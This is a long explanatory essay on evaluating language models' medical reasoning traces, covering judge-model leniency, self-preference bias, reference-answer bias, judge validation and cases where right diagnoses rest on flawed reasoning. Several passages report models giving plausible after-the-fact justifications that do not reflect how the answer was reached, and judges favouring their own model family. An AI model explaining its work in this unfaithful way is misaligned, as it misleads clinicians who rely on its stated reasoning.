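| GPT-OSS-20B | 98 / 90 | 56 / 41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96 / 96 | 59 / 49 |

Every direct judge accepted more than half of the problematic segments. Qwen3-30B caught only six of the 145.

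Different instructions may explain part of this leniency. The physicians could label a segment uncertain and were instructed to do so for partly true statements. The judges had only two options and no guidance on such statements. Even so, a judge that accepted every uncertain segment and rejected every incorrect one would have accepted only 49% of the problematic segments, so all eight judges must have accepted some incorrect segments.

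### Checking whether the steps support one another

In the audit, a language model never decides whether a segment is correct. It only judges whether earlier text supports the segment, and a fixed procedure does the rest:

1. The program pairs each segment with earlier text, which can be the patient's record, a previous segment or two of these together.
2. The language model decides whether the earlier text establishes the segment, weakly supports it, has no bearing on it or contradicts it.
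3. The program discards weak support if the nearest piece of supporting text is three or more segments back.
4. It then works backwards from each segment. A segment passes if it has support that the program can trace, link by link, to the patient's record.

Suppose a trace about the woman with the swollen calf contains the claim "She has had a clot before", which isn't in her record. Nothing supports it, so the audit labels it an orphan. A later segment, "Her earlier clot means she needs long-term treatment", has support only from the orphan, so the audit labels it unsupported, and both segments fail.

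In one of the real cases, a patient had recovered from testicular pain and had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum. The trace's conclusion was that he needed no further imaging, but the physician wanted a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testis. The audit rejected that conclusion because it depended on unsupported earlier claims. It also rejected a claim the physician had marked correct, that an emergency was unlikely.

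Kohli and colleagues conclude that the audit is more reliable than direct judging. Their main measure combines the share of correct segments accepted with the share of problematic segments caught, and rewards a balance between the two. The audit scored 0.55 to 0.58, while the same four models scored 0.08 to 0.37 when judging directly. But a coin toss would score 0.50, and two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.56 and 0.57 when judging directly.

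The audit's advantage comes largely from rejecting more segments of every kind. Without the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted correct segments 31 percentage points more often than problematic ones. With the audit, the largest such difference was 17 points, for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 4 showed a smaller difference in the audit than in direct judging. A clinician using the audit would have to recheck more than 40% of the correct segments.

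Some of those false alarms probably come from the audit's design, because medical reasoning relies on background facts, such as "surgery raises D-dimer", that the patient's record can't support. The audit also doesn't check whether statements are true, so a false claim early in a trace can support everything that follows. The audit is therefore better suited to finding breaks in an argument than to measuring factuality.

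### Finding planted errors

*MedPRMBench* tests judges on planted errors. For each of 6,500 questions, it contains a sound trace and a corrupted version of it. Language models introduced 14 types of error, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. Corrupted traces have about ten steps on average, of which about three are wrong. On a sample of 1,000 cases, pairs of physicians working independently agreed on 85% of the steps (kappa 0.69).

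The table gives results on the corrupted traces as percentages. The combined score averages two F1 scores, one for identifying wrong steps and one for identifying correct steps.

| Judge | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7 | 96.4 | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
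| Judge that accepts everything | 0.0 | 100.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar errors | 75.7 | 95.2 | 86.6 |

GPT-5.4 had the best combined score of the 20 models that judged without special training, but it rejected about a quarter of the correct steps. QwQ-32B caught most of the errors, yet its combined score was almost the same as that of the judge that accepts everything and so catches none. A hospital would use these two judges very differently, so it couldn't choose between them on the combined score alone.

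Even the trained model often missed errors of omission. It caught 98% of the steps with a wrong number or calculation, but only 69% of those with a missed safety check and 53% of those that skipped a prerequisite. One such omission is ordering a scan with contrast dye without mentioning kidney function.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught far more errors here than any direct judge did in the urology study. The judges in that study were mostly smaller models, and its problematic segments included many vague or partly true statements. Planted errors may also be more obvious than models' own mistakes. Newer judges might do better on both tests, but a hospital should still check its judge on real traces.

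### Why accuracy can hide a useless judge

About a third of the steps in the corrupted traces are wrong. In traces from a good model the share is usually much smaller, which makes a judge's overall accuracy misleading.

Suppose clinicians have labelled 1,000 steps and found 950 true and 50 false. A judge that accepts every step has 95% accuracy but catches none of the errors. A second judge catches 40 of the 50 false steps and wrongly flags 50 of the true ones, so it is right about 940 steps (40 + 900), for an accuracy of 94%.

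| Judge | False steps caught | True steps wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 95% |
| Second judge | 40 of 50 (80%) | 50 of 950 (5%) | 94% |

The second judge is less accurate but much more useful. The hand check of MedR-Bench found that about 99% of GPT-4o's factuality labels were correct, but this figure is also hard to interpret because most of the steps were true.

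A validation report should therefore give the share of false steps caught, the share of true steps wrongly flagged, and the number of steps each share is based on. Kappa is also useful here, because the first judge's kappa of zero shows that it agrees with clinicians no more often than expected by chance.

The report should also give the share of flags that are correct, which for the second judge is 40 of 90, or 44%. This share depends on how common errors are. If half of the 1,000 steps had been false, 94% of the flags from a judge with the same two error rates would have been correct. An evaluator who tests a judge on traces full of planted errors will therefore overestimate how far a doctor can trust a flag in practice.

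### Judges that favour their own model family

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote each one.

A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The gap appeared with and without a rubric, and it was only slightly smaller when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer.

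In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in judges for answers from other models in their family. They tested four open-weight families on general rather than medical tasks. An answer gained 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of support when the judge came from its family.

The researchers also show that this bias is easy to mismeasure. Comparing a judge's ratings of its own model family with its ratings of other families made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge look unbiased. This comparison was misleading because Qwen's answers were better. When the researchers instead compared different judges' ratings of the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 points.

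Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. The judges could predict this text more easily, and adjusting for that reduced the measured preference by 61%. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of pairs.

Neither study tested reasoning traces, and Ansari and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with physicians' own. But traces contain plenty of distinctive wording for a judge to recognise. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases such as "wait, let me think", which are common in raw thinking text, can sway a judge's verdict. Yes-or-no criteria may not prevent self-preference, since Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which it persisted even with such objective rubrics.

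### Judges that see the correct answer

A judge model given the correct answer may score sound reasoning lower because it led to the wrong conclusion, much as physicians find more faults when they know a diagnosis was wrong. The judge's prompt in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, published in September 2026, makes this bias likely.

The judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and the trace. The judge has to give all its scores in one reply, first for whether the answer is correct and how closely it matches the reference, then for coherence, evidence, hallucination, completeness and traceability. Because a language model writes its reply in order, the judge has already written its scores for the answer when it scores the reasoning.

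The answer also directly affects the overall score, because the researchers combine the match with the reference answer and other scores into a "trajectory value" from 0 to 1. Any correlation between trajectory value and correctness is therefore partly built in. The judge, Qwen3-8B, is also from the same model family as Qwen3-32B, which generated the traces.

One of the study's examples concerns a 95-year-old man with chest pain. The reference answer was that his condition was of medium severity.

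| Trace | Its answer | Hallucination score | Trajectory value | Experts' average rating out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Medium | 0.00 | 0.998 | 3.67 |
| Second | Severe | 0.63 | 0.481 | 2.67 |
| Third | Severe | 0.70 | 0.142 | 3.33 |

The hallucination score is supposed to be the share of statements with no basis in the case. Most of what the third trace states about the patient, including his kidney disease, unstable angina and stable vital signs, is in his record, so a score of 0.70 is hard to justify. The wrong answer may have influenced it. The three experts rated the first and third traces almost equally, but the judge put them near opposite ends of its scale.

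One case doesn't show how often this happens. The three experts also rated 300 traces, and two of them ranked the traces in a moderately similar order to the judge (Kendall's tau of 0.28 to 0.46 on every scale except hallucination). But the judge and the experts could agree partly because both preferred traces with the right answer. Comparing their ratings separately for traces with right and wrong answers would remove that explanation.

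Completeness scores can also include the answer, though less visibly. MedR-Bench counts the final diagnosis as one of the reference steps, so in a case with five steps, a correct diagnosis alone adds 0.20 to the score. An evaluator who wants to know whether good reasoning goes with correct answers should leave that step out.

### A procedure for validating a judge

Researchers often check their judges too lightly. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), one medical student checked the judge's scores for 355 steps. That can reveal gross errors, but without a second person, nobody can tell whether a disagreement was the judge's mistake or the student's. A more thorough check could go as follows:

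1. **Choose the judge and fix its instructions.** Use a judge from a different family than the models under test. If the test covers every major family, use judges from several and report their scores separately. Record the version and the full prompt.
2. **Separate the scores.** Use the two stages suggested for human raters, with a separate request for each, so that the judge scores coherence and efficiency without seeing the reference answer.
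3. **Select the traces.** Take a random sample from every model under test, including right and wrong answers, and leave out any case used to write the prompt. If the sample contains few errors, add a separate set of traces with planted errors and report its results separately.
4. **Have clinicians label the steps.** Use at least two independent raters and a third for disagreements, as when clinicians score traces with a rubric, and hide the judge's verdicts from all of them.
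5. **Compare the judge with the clinicians on each criterion.** *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating each criterion separately, and cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Include a judge that accepts everything as a baseline.
6. **Test for bias.** Score some traces twice, with and without the reference answer. Remove phrases such as "wait, let me think" from others. If the judge compares traces in pairs, swap their order. Large changes in the scores mean that the judge is responding to something other than the reasoning.
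7. **Apply a standard set in advance.** The evaluator might require the judge to catch 80% of dangerous errors. Catching 40 of 50 isn't enough to establish that, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With 160 of 200, it still runs from about 74% to 85%. Clinicians should keep scoring any criterion on which the judge falls short.
8. **Repeat the check after any change.** A new version of the judge, a new prompt or a new kind of trace can change the error rates, so clinicians should label a fresh sample each time.

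## When the recommendation is right and the reasoning is not

Once clinicians or a validated judge have scored the traces, an evaluator can compare those scores with the scores for the answers. The evaluator has to pair them case by case, because averages for a whole benchmark aren't enough.

Suppose a model answers 100 cases like that of the woman with the swollen calf. One group of clinicians marks each answer right or wrong. Another group reads the traces without knowing which answers were right and judges each one sound or unsound.

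| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model answers 80 of 100 cases correctly, but its reasoning is unsound in 20 of those 80. Another model could have the same accuracy with unsound reasoning in 60 of its 80 correct cases.

Reporting the average reasoning score alongside accuracy still doesn't show how often a right answer came with unsound reasoning. If 80% of answers were right and 70% of traces were sound, right answers with unsound reasoning could make up anywhere from 10% to 30% of all cases.

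A doctor can also use the full table to judge how much a trace should affect her trust in an answer. This model is right in 60 of 70 cases (86%) when its reasoning is sound and in 20 of 30 (67%) when it isn't.

These counts depend on what the clinicians call unsound. If one misquoted heart rate is enough, they will judge the reasoning unsound for many more of the 80 right answers than if the flaw has to affect the recommendation. A study should state its rule and, ideally, show the table under a stricter and a more lenient one.

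For *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, two physicians looked for false logic in 100 of GPT-4's explanations without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade. They then compared the explanations for right answers with those for wrong ones. But hiding the question also hides the patient's details, so a rater can't spot an invented finding.

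### Correlations across models and across cases

Many studies report a correlation between reasoning scores and accuracy, often with one data point per model. Such a correlation can be perfect even if the quality of a trace does not predict whether its answer is right. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 cases.

| Model | Right answers | Sound traces | Sound traces among right answers | Sound traces among wrong answers |
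| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 50 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| B | 70 | 60 | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| C | 80 | 70 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Across the models, accuracy and trace soundness rise together, so their correlation is 1. Within each model it is 0, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to have sound traces. This could happen if larger, better-trained models answer more cases correctly and write sounder traces, while the answer in any one case doesn't depend on the trace's content.

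MedCaseReasoning reports a correlation of 0.71 across models between how full their traces are and how often their diagnoses are right. A hospital can use this to choose between models. A doctor reading one trace can't use it to judge whether a fuller trace makes a diagnosis more likely to be right, because that depends on the correlation across cases.

Even across models, whether reasoning scores track correctness depends on which score researchers use. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), a study of general rather than medical tasks, logical coherence had almost no correlation with correctness (r = −0.083, n = 28). Phi-2, a small older model, had the highest coherence score and the lowest correctness score.

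The strongest evidence that diagnosis and reasoning scores are linked across cases comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on real inpatient records from a public hospital in South Africa. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 across cases. The models' average scores were close together, so differences between models can't explain most of this correlation.

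The scoring method might explain some of the link between the two scores. The same jury of three language models gave both, comparing each response with the expert panel's diagnosis and reasoning. If the panel argued for a clot, a response that argued carefully for pneumonia would lose marks on both. Hard cases would also lower both scores. An evaluator could remove the effect of difficulty by having a model answer each case many times and checking whether, within each case, its better traces led to right answers more often than its worse ones.

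### The rheumatoid arthritis study

*Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking figures on right answers with bad reasoning, an accuracy of 95% with 68% of the logic incorrect. Ferdinan and colleagues include these figures in their survey, but the evidence behind them is thin.

The researchers collected questionnaires from 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. Of these patients, 85% had rheumatoid arthritis. Six models predicted whether each patient had the disease. Each model was tested alone, with access to earlier patients' records, and as two or three copies that checked one another's work using those records. Ferdinan and colleagues describe the system as a reasoning model, but the six were ordinary language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

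The best combination was about 95% accurate on 60 patients. If those patients had the same mix of diagnoses as the full set, a program that always answered "rheumatoid arthritis" would have scored 85%. Several combinations scored less than that, between 70% and 78%.

Experts then judged the explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. They rated each one correct, slightly flawed or seriously flawed. The table gives accuracy on these ten patients, followed by the share of explanations the experts rated correct.

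| Set-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 90% / 10% | 90% / 40% |
| One copy with earlier records | 100% / 40% | 100% / 40% |
| Two copies with earlier records | 90% / 10% | 90% / 20% |
| Three copies with earlier records | 60% / 40% | 90% / 40% |

In the second row, each model diagnosed all ten patients correctly but only 40% of its explanations were correct, so the other six must have been flawed. With only ten patients, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% runs from about 17% to 69%.

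Maharana and colleagues don't show how they arrived at 68%. They apply it to "reasoning tokens" in one place and to whole explanations in another. The eight results in the table average 30% correct, which would leave 70% flawed, but that figure includes minor flaws. Their results for Gemini imply serious flaws in 40% to 60% of explanations, depending on the set-up.

The explanations also probably did not influence the diagnoses. The diagnosis prompt instructed the model to write only the diagnosis. A separate prompt supplied the diagnosis, listed 12 factors to consider and asked for reasons, so the experts were apparently rating justifications written after the diagnoses.

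In one seriously flawed explanation, Gemini listed a 45-year-old woman's pain, which got worse with activity and better with rest, as support for rheumatoid arthritis. According to the prompt, inflammatory arthritis usually follows the opposite pattern. Gemini also cited a previous diagnosis of the disease, but the only such diagnosis in her record was the one her doctor had just made, so Gemini may have used the answer as evidence for that same answer.

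*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, did include reasoning models and used 50 new cases for each combination of model and set-up. Three rheumatology doctors rated the explanations. DeepSeek-R1 had the best accuracy, at 82%, and 28 of its 50 explanations were correct. If both figures come from the same set-up, which the abstract doesn't specify, at least 13 of its 41 right diagnoses had flawed explanations. Only six of QwQ's 50 explanations were correct.

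About 84% of the patients in the follow-up's database had rheumatoid arthritis, so even 82% accuracy may be no better than diagnosing everyone with it. Both studies support the claim that some right diagnoses come with bad explanations, but neither reliably estimates how often this happens, especially in current models.

### Counting flaws among right answers

A better estimate would come from grading only the reasons behind right answers. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, did this with the exam Spanish doctors take to enter specialty training. Four open-weight models from 2025, with any thinking mode switched off, answered questions and gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Llama-3.3-70B compared these reasons with physicians' published commentary on 108 questions. It accepted a reason that differed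 from the physician's if it was medically correct and sufficient.

Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of right answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. Confidence was about the same for these answers as for those with sound reasons, so a hospital couldn't use it to find the unsound reasoning.

Counting right answers with "at least one" bad reason makes the problem look larger than counting individual reasons would. Most questions have three wrong options. If a model had an independent 10% chance of giving a bad reason for each one, about 27% of its right answers would contain at least one bad reason (1 − 0.9³). The judge also labelled vague reasons as wrong, though these are less worrying than false ones.

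Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's GPT-4V gave flawed explanations for more than a third of the medical image questions it answered correctly. Moëll and colleagues, by contrast, judged DeepSeek-R1's medical reasoning excellent overall, with few mistakes.

### Medical calculations where every stage must be right

Calculations make unsound reasoning easier to identify because each stage has a definite answer. Doctors use them to estimate kidney function or the risk of a clot, for example. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, took the benchmark MedCalc-Bench, removed 108 faulty cases and kept 940. A judge model, from DeepSeek, then checked four things in each response:

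1. The formula or scoring rule is the right one.
2. The values match the patient's record.
3. The arithmetic is correct.
4. The final answer is correct.

A response passed only if all four were right. Under this rule, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. If both figures cover the same cases, about three in ten of the answers that the original benchmark accepted failed the new check.

Some of those answers failed because they were numerically wrong. The original benchmark accepted any number within 5% of the correct one, while Wang and colleagues required agreement to up to two decimal places. The 19-point fall therefore includes both right answers with bad working and answers that were only approximately right.

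One case shows both problems. A 57-year-old man had a blood sodium of 127 mmol/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. High glucose makes sodium look low, so doctors correct for it. The question named the formula to use:

Corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

The correct calculation is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100), or 137.2. The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527, or 135.4. Its input values and arithmetic were correct, but it used the wrong multiplier and did not subtract 100. The original benchmark accepted any answer from 130.4 to 144.1, so it marked this one correct.

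The two mistakes partly cancelled. The smaller multiplier alone would have given 133.8, and not subtracting 100 brought the result closer to the correct one. In a patient with the same sodium and a glucose of 1,000, the model's formula would give a result that is 5.6 too low, compared with 1.8 here.

The 5% margin is especially lenient for this formula. If the man's glucose had been 250, the corrected sodium would have been 130.6, and a model that skipped the correction and answered 127 would still have passed.

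The judge's mistakes could also have lowered the stricter score. Medical experts checked 46 responses, and the judge agreed with them 90% of the time on the formula but only 78% on the values. A response must pass all four stages, so if the judge rejected 5% of correct work at each stage, independently, a perfect model would score only 81% (0.95⁴).

The benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. The faulty cases that Wang and colleagues removed included some with wrong units and wrong scoring rules. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) also describes questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and suggests rewarding a model for saying so. When the key is wrong, the benchmark can mark a soundly reasoned answer wrong or accept a badly reasoned one that happens to match the key.

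### Flawed reasoning and cancer recommendations

Unlike calculations, most treatment decisions have no correct formula. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4, a 2023 model, which they told to think step by step. They developed a classification of errors from 600 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 responses about prostate cancer notes from 24 patients. The questions ranged from finding a fact in the notes to recommending treatment.

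The classification separates comprehension errors, such as misunderstanding the question, from reasoning errors. It divides reasoning errors into incorrect steps and missing steps, with three types of each. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Meaning | Example for the woman with the swollen calf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | A step relies on a false fact | A normal D-dimer result rules out a clot in every patient |
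| Anchoring bias | A step puts too much weight on one finding | Pain on breathing in means that she has pneumonia |
| Chart context error | The layout of the notes distorts the information | An old X-ray report copied into today's note is a new result |
| Confirmation bias | The model doesn't check that the information suits the answer | Her fast heart rate supports a clot, with no thought of other causes |
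| Premature closure | The model reaches an appropriate answer with too little evidence | She needs a scan because her calf is swollen |
| Stark omission | The model ignores information that it needs | The trace never mentions her surgery |

Premature closure, as defined here, is a right answer without enough reasoning behind it. The other types can lead to right or wrong answers.

The abstract reports errors in 23.1% of GPT-4's interpretations, while the discussion gives 19.7%. The lower figure may cover prostate cancer only, since combining it with the 27.4% error rate for the other cancers would give about 23%. Reasoning errors made up 85.4% of all errors.

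Kenaston and colleagues don't report how many right recommendations had flawed reasoning. Neither percentage gives that share, because the responses with errors include wrong answers.

Flawed reasoning and bad recommendations tended to occur together. Reviewers compared 487 recommendations with American cancer guidelines and rated their likely effect on the patient from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (optimal). Recommendations with reasoning errors departed from the guidelines more often and had significantly lower ratings. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and stark omission were especially common among the potentially harmful recommendations.

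This is a correlation across the responses of one model, which is the kind a doctor needs. Part of it may come from the annotation method, because the annotators who looked for errors read the recommendation along with the reasoning. A bad recommendation could have made them look harder for a flaw, or they could have counted the recommendation itself as one. Still, the result is a reason to take errors in a trace seriously, even though some traces with right answers contain them too.

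### How unsound reasoning can lead to a right answer

Errors can cancel in a diagnosis as well as in a sodium calculation. Doctors use the Wells score to estimate the risk of a clot in the lung. It gives 1.5 points each for a heart rate above 100 and a previous clot. If a trace wrongly listed the woman's heart rate as 92 and included a previous clot she never had, her total would be unchanged and the model would still recommend the scan. In another patient, either mistake alone could change the recommendation.

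A model can also reach the right answer by recalling it from training. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* looked for signs of recall in current exam answers. A judge model classified the explanations for 238 of GPT-5.2's right answers, and on the Spanish medical exam it labelled more of them clinical reasoning than recall. No clinician checked the labels. A model that remembered an answer could still write a convincing argument for it, so the explanation alone can't rule out recall.

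A model can sometimes make the right recommendation from a single clue. A swollen calf after surgery points so strongly to a clot that a model could misjudge the fever, the heart rate and the D-dimer test and still recommend the right scan. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) describes models that relied on familiar diagnostic patterns instead of checking the evidence they had, and sometimes reached the right answer while disregarding that evidence altogether.

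*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) required models to collect the evidence themselves, then scored whether each could support its diagnosis with a full chain of findings, including negative ones, from what it had collected. A Gemini model diagnosed 49% of cases correctly and scored 43% for evidence. Another model was slightly less accurate (46%) but had the highest evidence score (54%). A hospital that wanted diagnoses it could check might reasonably prefer the second model.

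Some reasoning steps have no effect on the answer. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave two models 171 exam questions with the correct medical image, with no image, and with an image from a different question. Accuracy was the same in all three conditions. If one of these models had described an X-ray in its reasoning, the description could have been completely wrong without lowering the model's score.

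In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), explanations scored lower for faithfulness when the answer was right (0.21) than when it was wrong (0.40). The study attributes this to shortcuts that models later justify in plausible clinical language, though easy questions may also need little written reasoning.

Written steps matter more in calculations. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o got 14% of the equation questions right when it gave only a number and 44% when it wrote out its working, even though every stage then had to be correct. An error in the working is therefore more likely to affect the answer than an error in describing an image that the model doesn't use.

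### Harmless slips

A recommendation can still be good when the reasoning behind it contains an error. If a trace puts a patient's surgery two weeks ago instead of three, the surgery is still recent, her risk is still high, and she still needs the scan the model recommended. Doctors make similar mistakes in their own notes, and these usually don't change the patient's care.

Errors in traces are often not severe. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations contained errors, none of them critical. The rubric in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) classifies a digression that the model corrects as a minor issue, but a right answer supported by faulty reasoning as a potential risk to the patient.

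An evaluator can test whether a flawed step matters by correcting it and checking whether the recommendation still follows. It does after correcting the date of the surgery. But if the trace recommends a scan because "every patient with pain on breathing in needs one", correcting that claim leaves nothing in the trace to support the scan. The same reasoning would send people with a pulled chest muscle for unnecessary scans.

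A false statement can pass this test and still need a safety flag. For example, a trace might contain the claim that a normal D-dimer result rules out a clot in every patient, but recommend the scan for other reasons.

Suppose this test shows that, of the 20 right answers with unsound reasoning in the table of 100 cases, 12 have only harmless slips in their reasoning. The model then has 72 right answers with adequate support and eight without. An evaluator who reported only the 80% accuracy would miss those eight, and reporting only the 20 would overstate the problem.

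The doctor treating a patient doesn't yet know which answers are right. If she rejected all 30 recommendations with unsound reasoning, she would avoid 10 wrong answers but lose 20 right ones. She would do better to check the flawed step and see whether the recommendation still holds. Rejecting the scan because the trace has the wrong date for the surgery could leave a clot in the woman's lung untreated.

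## When the reasoning scores well and the recommendation is wrong

In the invented table of 100 cases, ten of the 20 wrong answers came with sound reasoning. A doctor who relies on traces to catch mistakes will find these ten the hardest to spot, because she will see little wrong in the reasoning. OncoRounds, a benchmark from July 2026, gives some idea of how often sound reasoning accompanies a wrong answer.

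### Twenty blood cancer cases in three rounds

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tests models on 20 difficult cases. A haematologist invented the cases so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training, and other specialists reviewed them. Each case has three rounds: the first presentation, the hospital work-up, and a final round in which genetic results and the treatment history become available. The model has to request each piece of information separately. When it stops requesting information, it gives a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

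Five copies of GPT-5 Mini graded each part of the answer against the haematologist's reference, and the majority grade counted. A partially correct item earned half credit. Overall accuracy is the average of the scores for diagnosis, alternatives and treatment.

The 32 models averaged 56.3%, with 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 68.1%. All 32 models are older than today's leading ones.

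| | First presentation | Hospital work-up | Final round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Available information obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| Diagnosis partially correct | 34% | 49% | 47% |
| Diagnosis incorrect | 17% | 7% | 12% |
| Average overall score | 58% | 55% | 51% |

The reference answers became more demanding in later rounds, so the falling scores don't mean that extra information made the models worse. In one case, "acute leukaemia" was enough in the first round, but answers in the final round had to include the subtype and say that the disease had returned after a transplant.

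Full thinking text was available for 17 models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,008 of these traces on an adapted version of R-IDEA, with a separate score for each round. The traces averaged 8.22 out of 10, and 91.1% reached 6, the usual threshold for high quality. The same 17 models averaged about 58% accuracy, so the contrast between reasoning scores and accuracy doesn't come from comparing different sets of models.

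The researchers don't report how often a high trace score accompanied a flawed diagnosis, but their counts imply a minimum. In the final round, the 17 models gave 337 diagnoses, of which 189 were not fully correct. Only about 90 traces in the whole study scored below 6. Even if all of these, and about a dozen missing traces, belonged to the 189 flawed diagnoses, the other 87 (26% of the 337) would have had passing traces. If the low-scoring traces were spread evenly over the rounds and diagnoses, the share would be about half.

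"Flawed" here includes partially correct answers, which made up four in five of the final diagnoses that weren't fully correct across all 32 models. Usually, the model had named the right disease but missed its subtype, its risk group or the fact that it had returned.

### "Decorrelated", with a correlation of 0.56

According to the abstract, reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy". But in the results section, the models' average R-IDEA scores have a moderate positive correlation (0.56) with their overall accuracy, so the two statements can't both describe the same comparison.

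The correlation of 0.56 means that models with better traces tended to give better answers, but with only 17 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.82. When the three least accurate models are removed from the published scores, the correlation falls to only about 0.16, although removing models from one end of the range usually lowers a correlation anyway. Some models are far from the general pattern.

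| Model | Average R-IDEA score | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.58 | 64.9% |
| GLM 5 | 9.40 | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.90 | 56.4% |
| GLM 4.7 | 8.43 | 50.3% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 7.82 | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.53 | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.40 | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.45 | 50.0% |

"Decorrelated" probably refers to the gap between 91.1% and 56.3%. That gap isn't evidence about correlation. If one examiner gives every student 30 marks more than another, their marks still correlate perfectly. The two percentages also measure different things, since the first is the share of traces above a threshold set for trainees' notes and the second is an average that includes half credit.

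From the first round to the last, overall scores fell by seven points, while R-IDEA scores rose slightly for most models. The researchers suggest that R-IDEA may measure how coherent a trace is within one round and miss what went wrong over the whole case.

The researchers don't report the correlation across cases, which is the one a doctor reading a single trace needs.

The trace scores are also less certain than the answer scores. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the 17 models. Claude models took three of the four highest places, and judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own family. Any such bias can't have been uniform, because the judge ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 11th and Claude Haiku 4.5 14th. But the Claude models were also among the most accurate, so any bias probably raised the correlation between trace scores and accuracy. The judge's comments also mention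 the reference diagnoses, so it apparently had the correct answers when it scored the reasoning.

One author checked a random 50 of the 1,008 trace scores, but the paper doesn't report how often he agreed with the judge. The researchers tested the answer judge much more thoroughly, comparing its scores with a haematologist's on 1,007 items (weighted kappa 0.80).

### Sound reasoning on too little information

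Accuracy correlated more strongly with the share of available information a model obtained (0.69) than with its trace score. Better models may just request more information, but a missing result can make an answer wrong even when the model reasons well about the rest.

One case concerns a 71-year-old man whose bone marrow disease had turned into acute myeloid leukaemia. In its final trace, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote that a chromosome analysis was critical for judging his risk but missing. It then concluded that the final round required an answer, not another request. The judge gave this trace at least 9 points, found no errors and called the reasoning excellent. The diagnosis earned only half credit, partly because it left out the man's complex chromosome changes.

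The instructions may have contributed to the problem by requiring a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan in the final round. In their traces, GLM 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treat this requirement as a reason to stop asking questions. Some of the drop from 57% to 26% of available information may therefore reflect how the models understood the task. The researchers interpret the drop as a systematic failure to seek information, but Kimi K2 Thinking's trace identified exactly what information was missing.

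R-IDEA is poorly suited to catching this fault because, in its original form, it gives no points for requesting a missing test. The OncoRounds paper uses its own version and defines one of the four parts in two different ways, as explaining how findings support a diagnosis in the methods section and as depth of investigation in the appendix. Whichever definition the judge used, that part had the highest average score of the four, at 91% of the available points.

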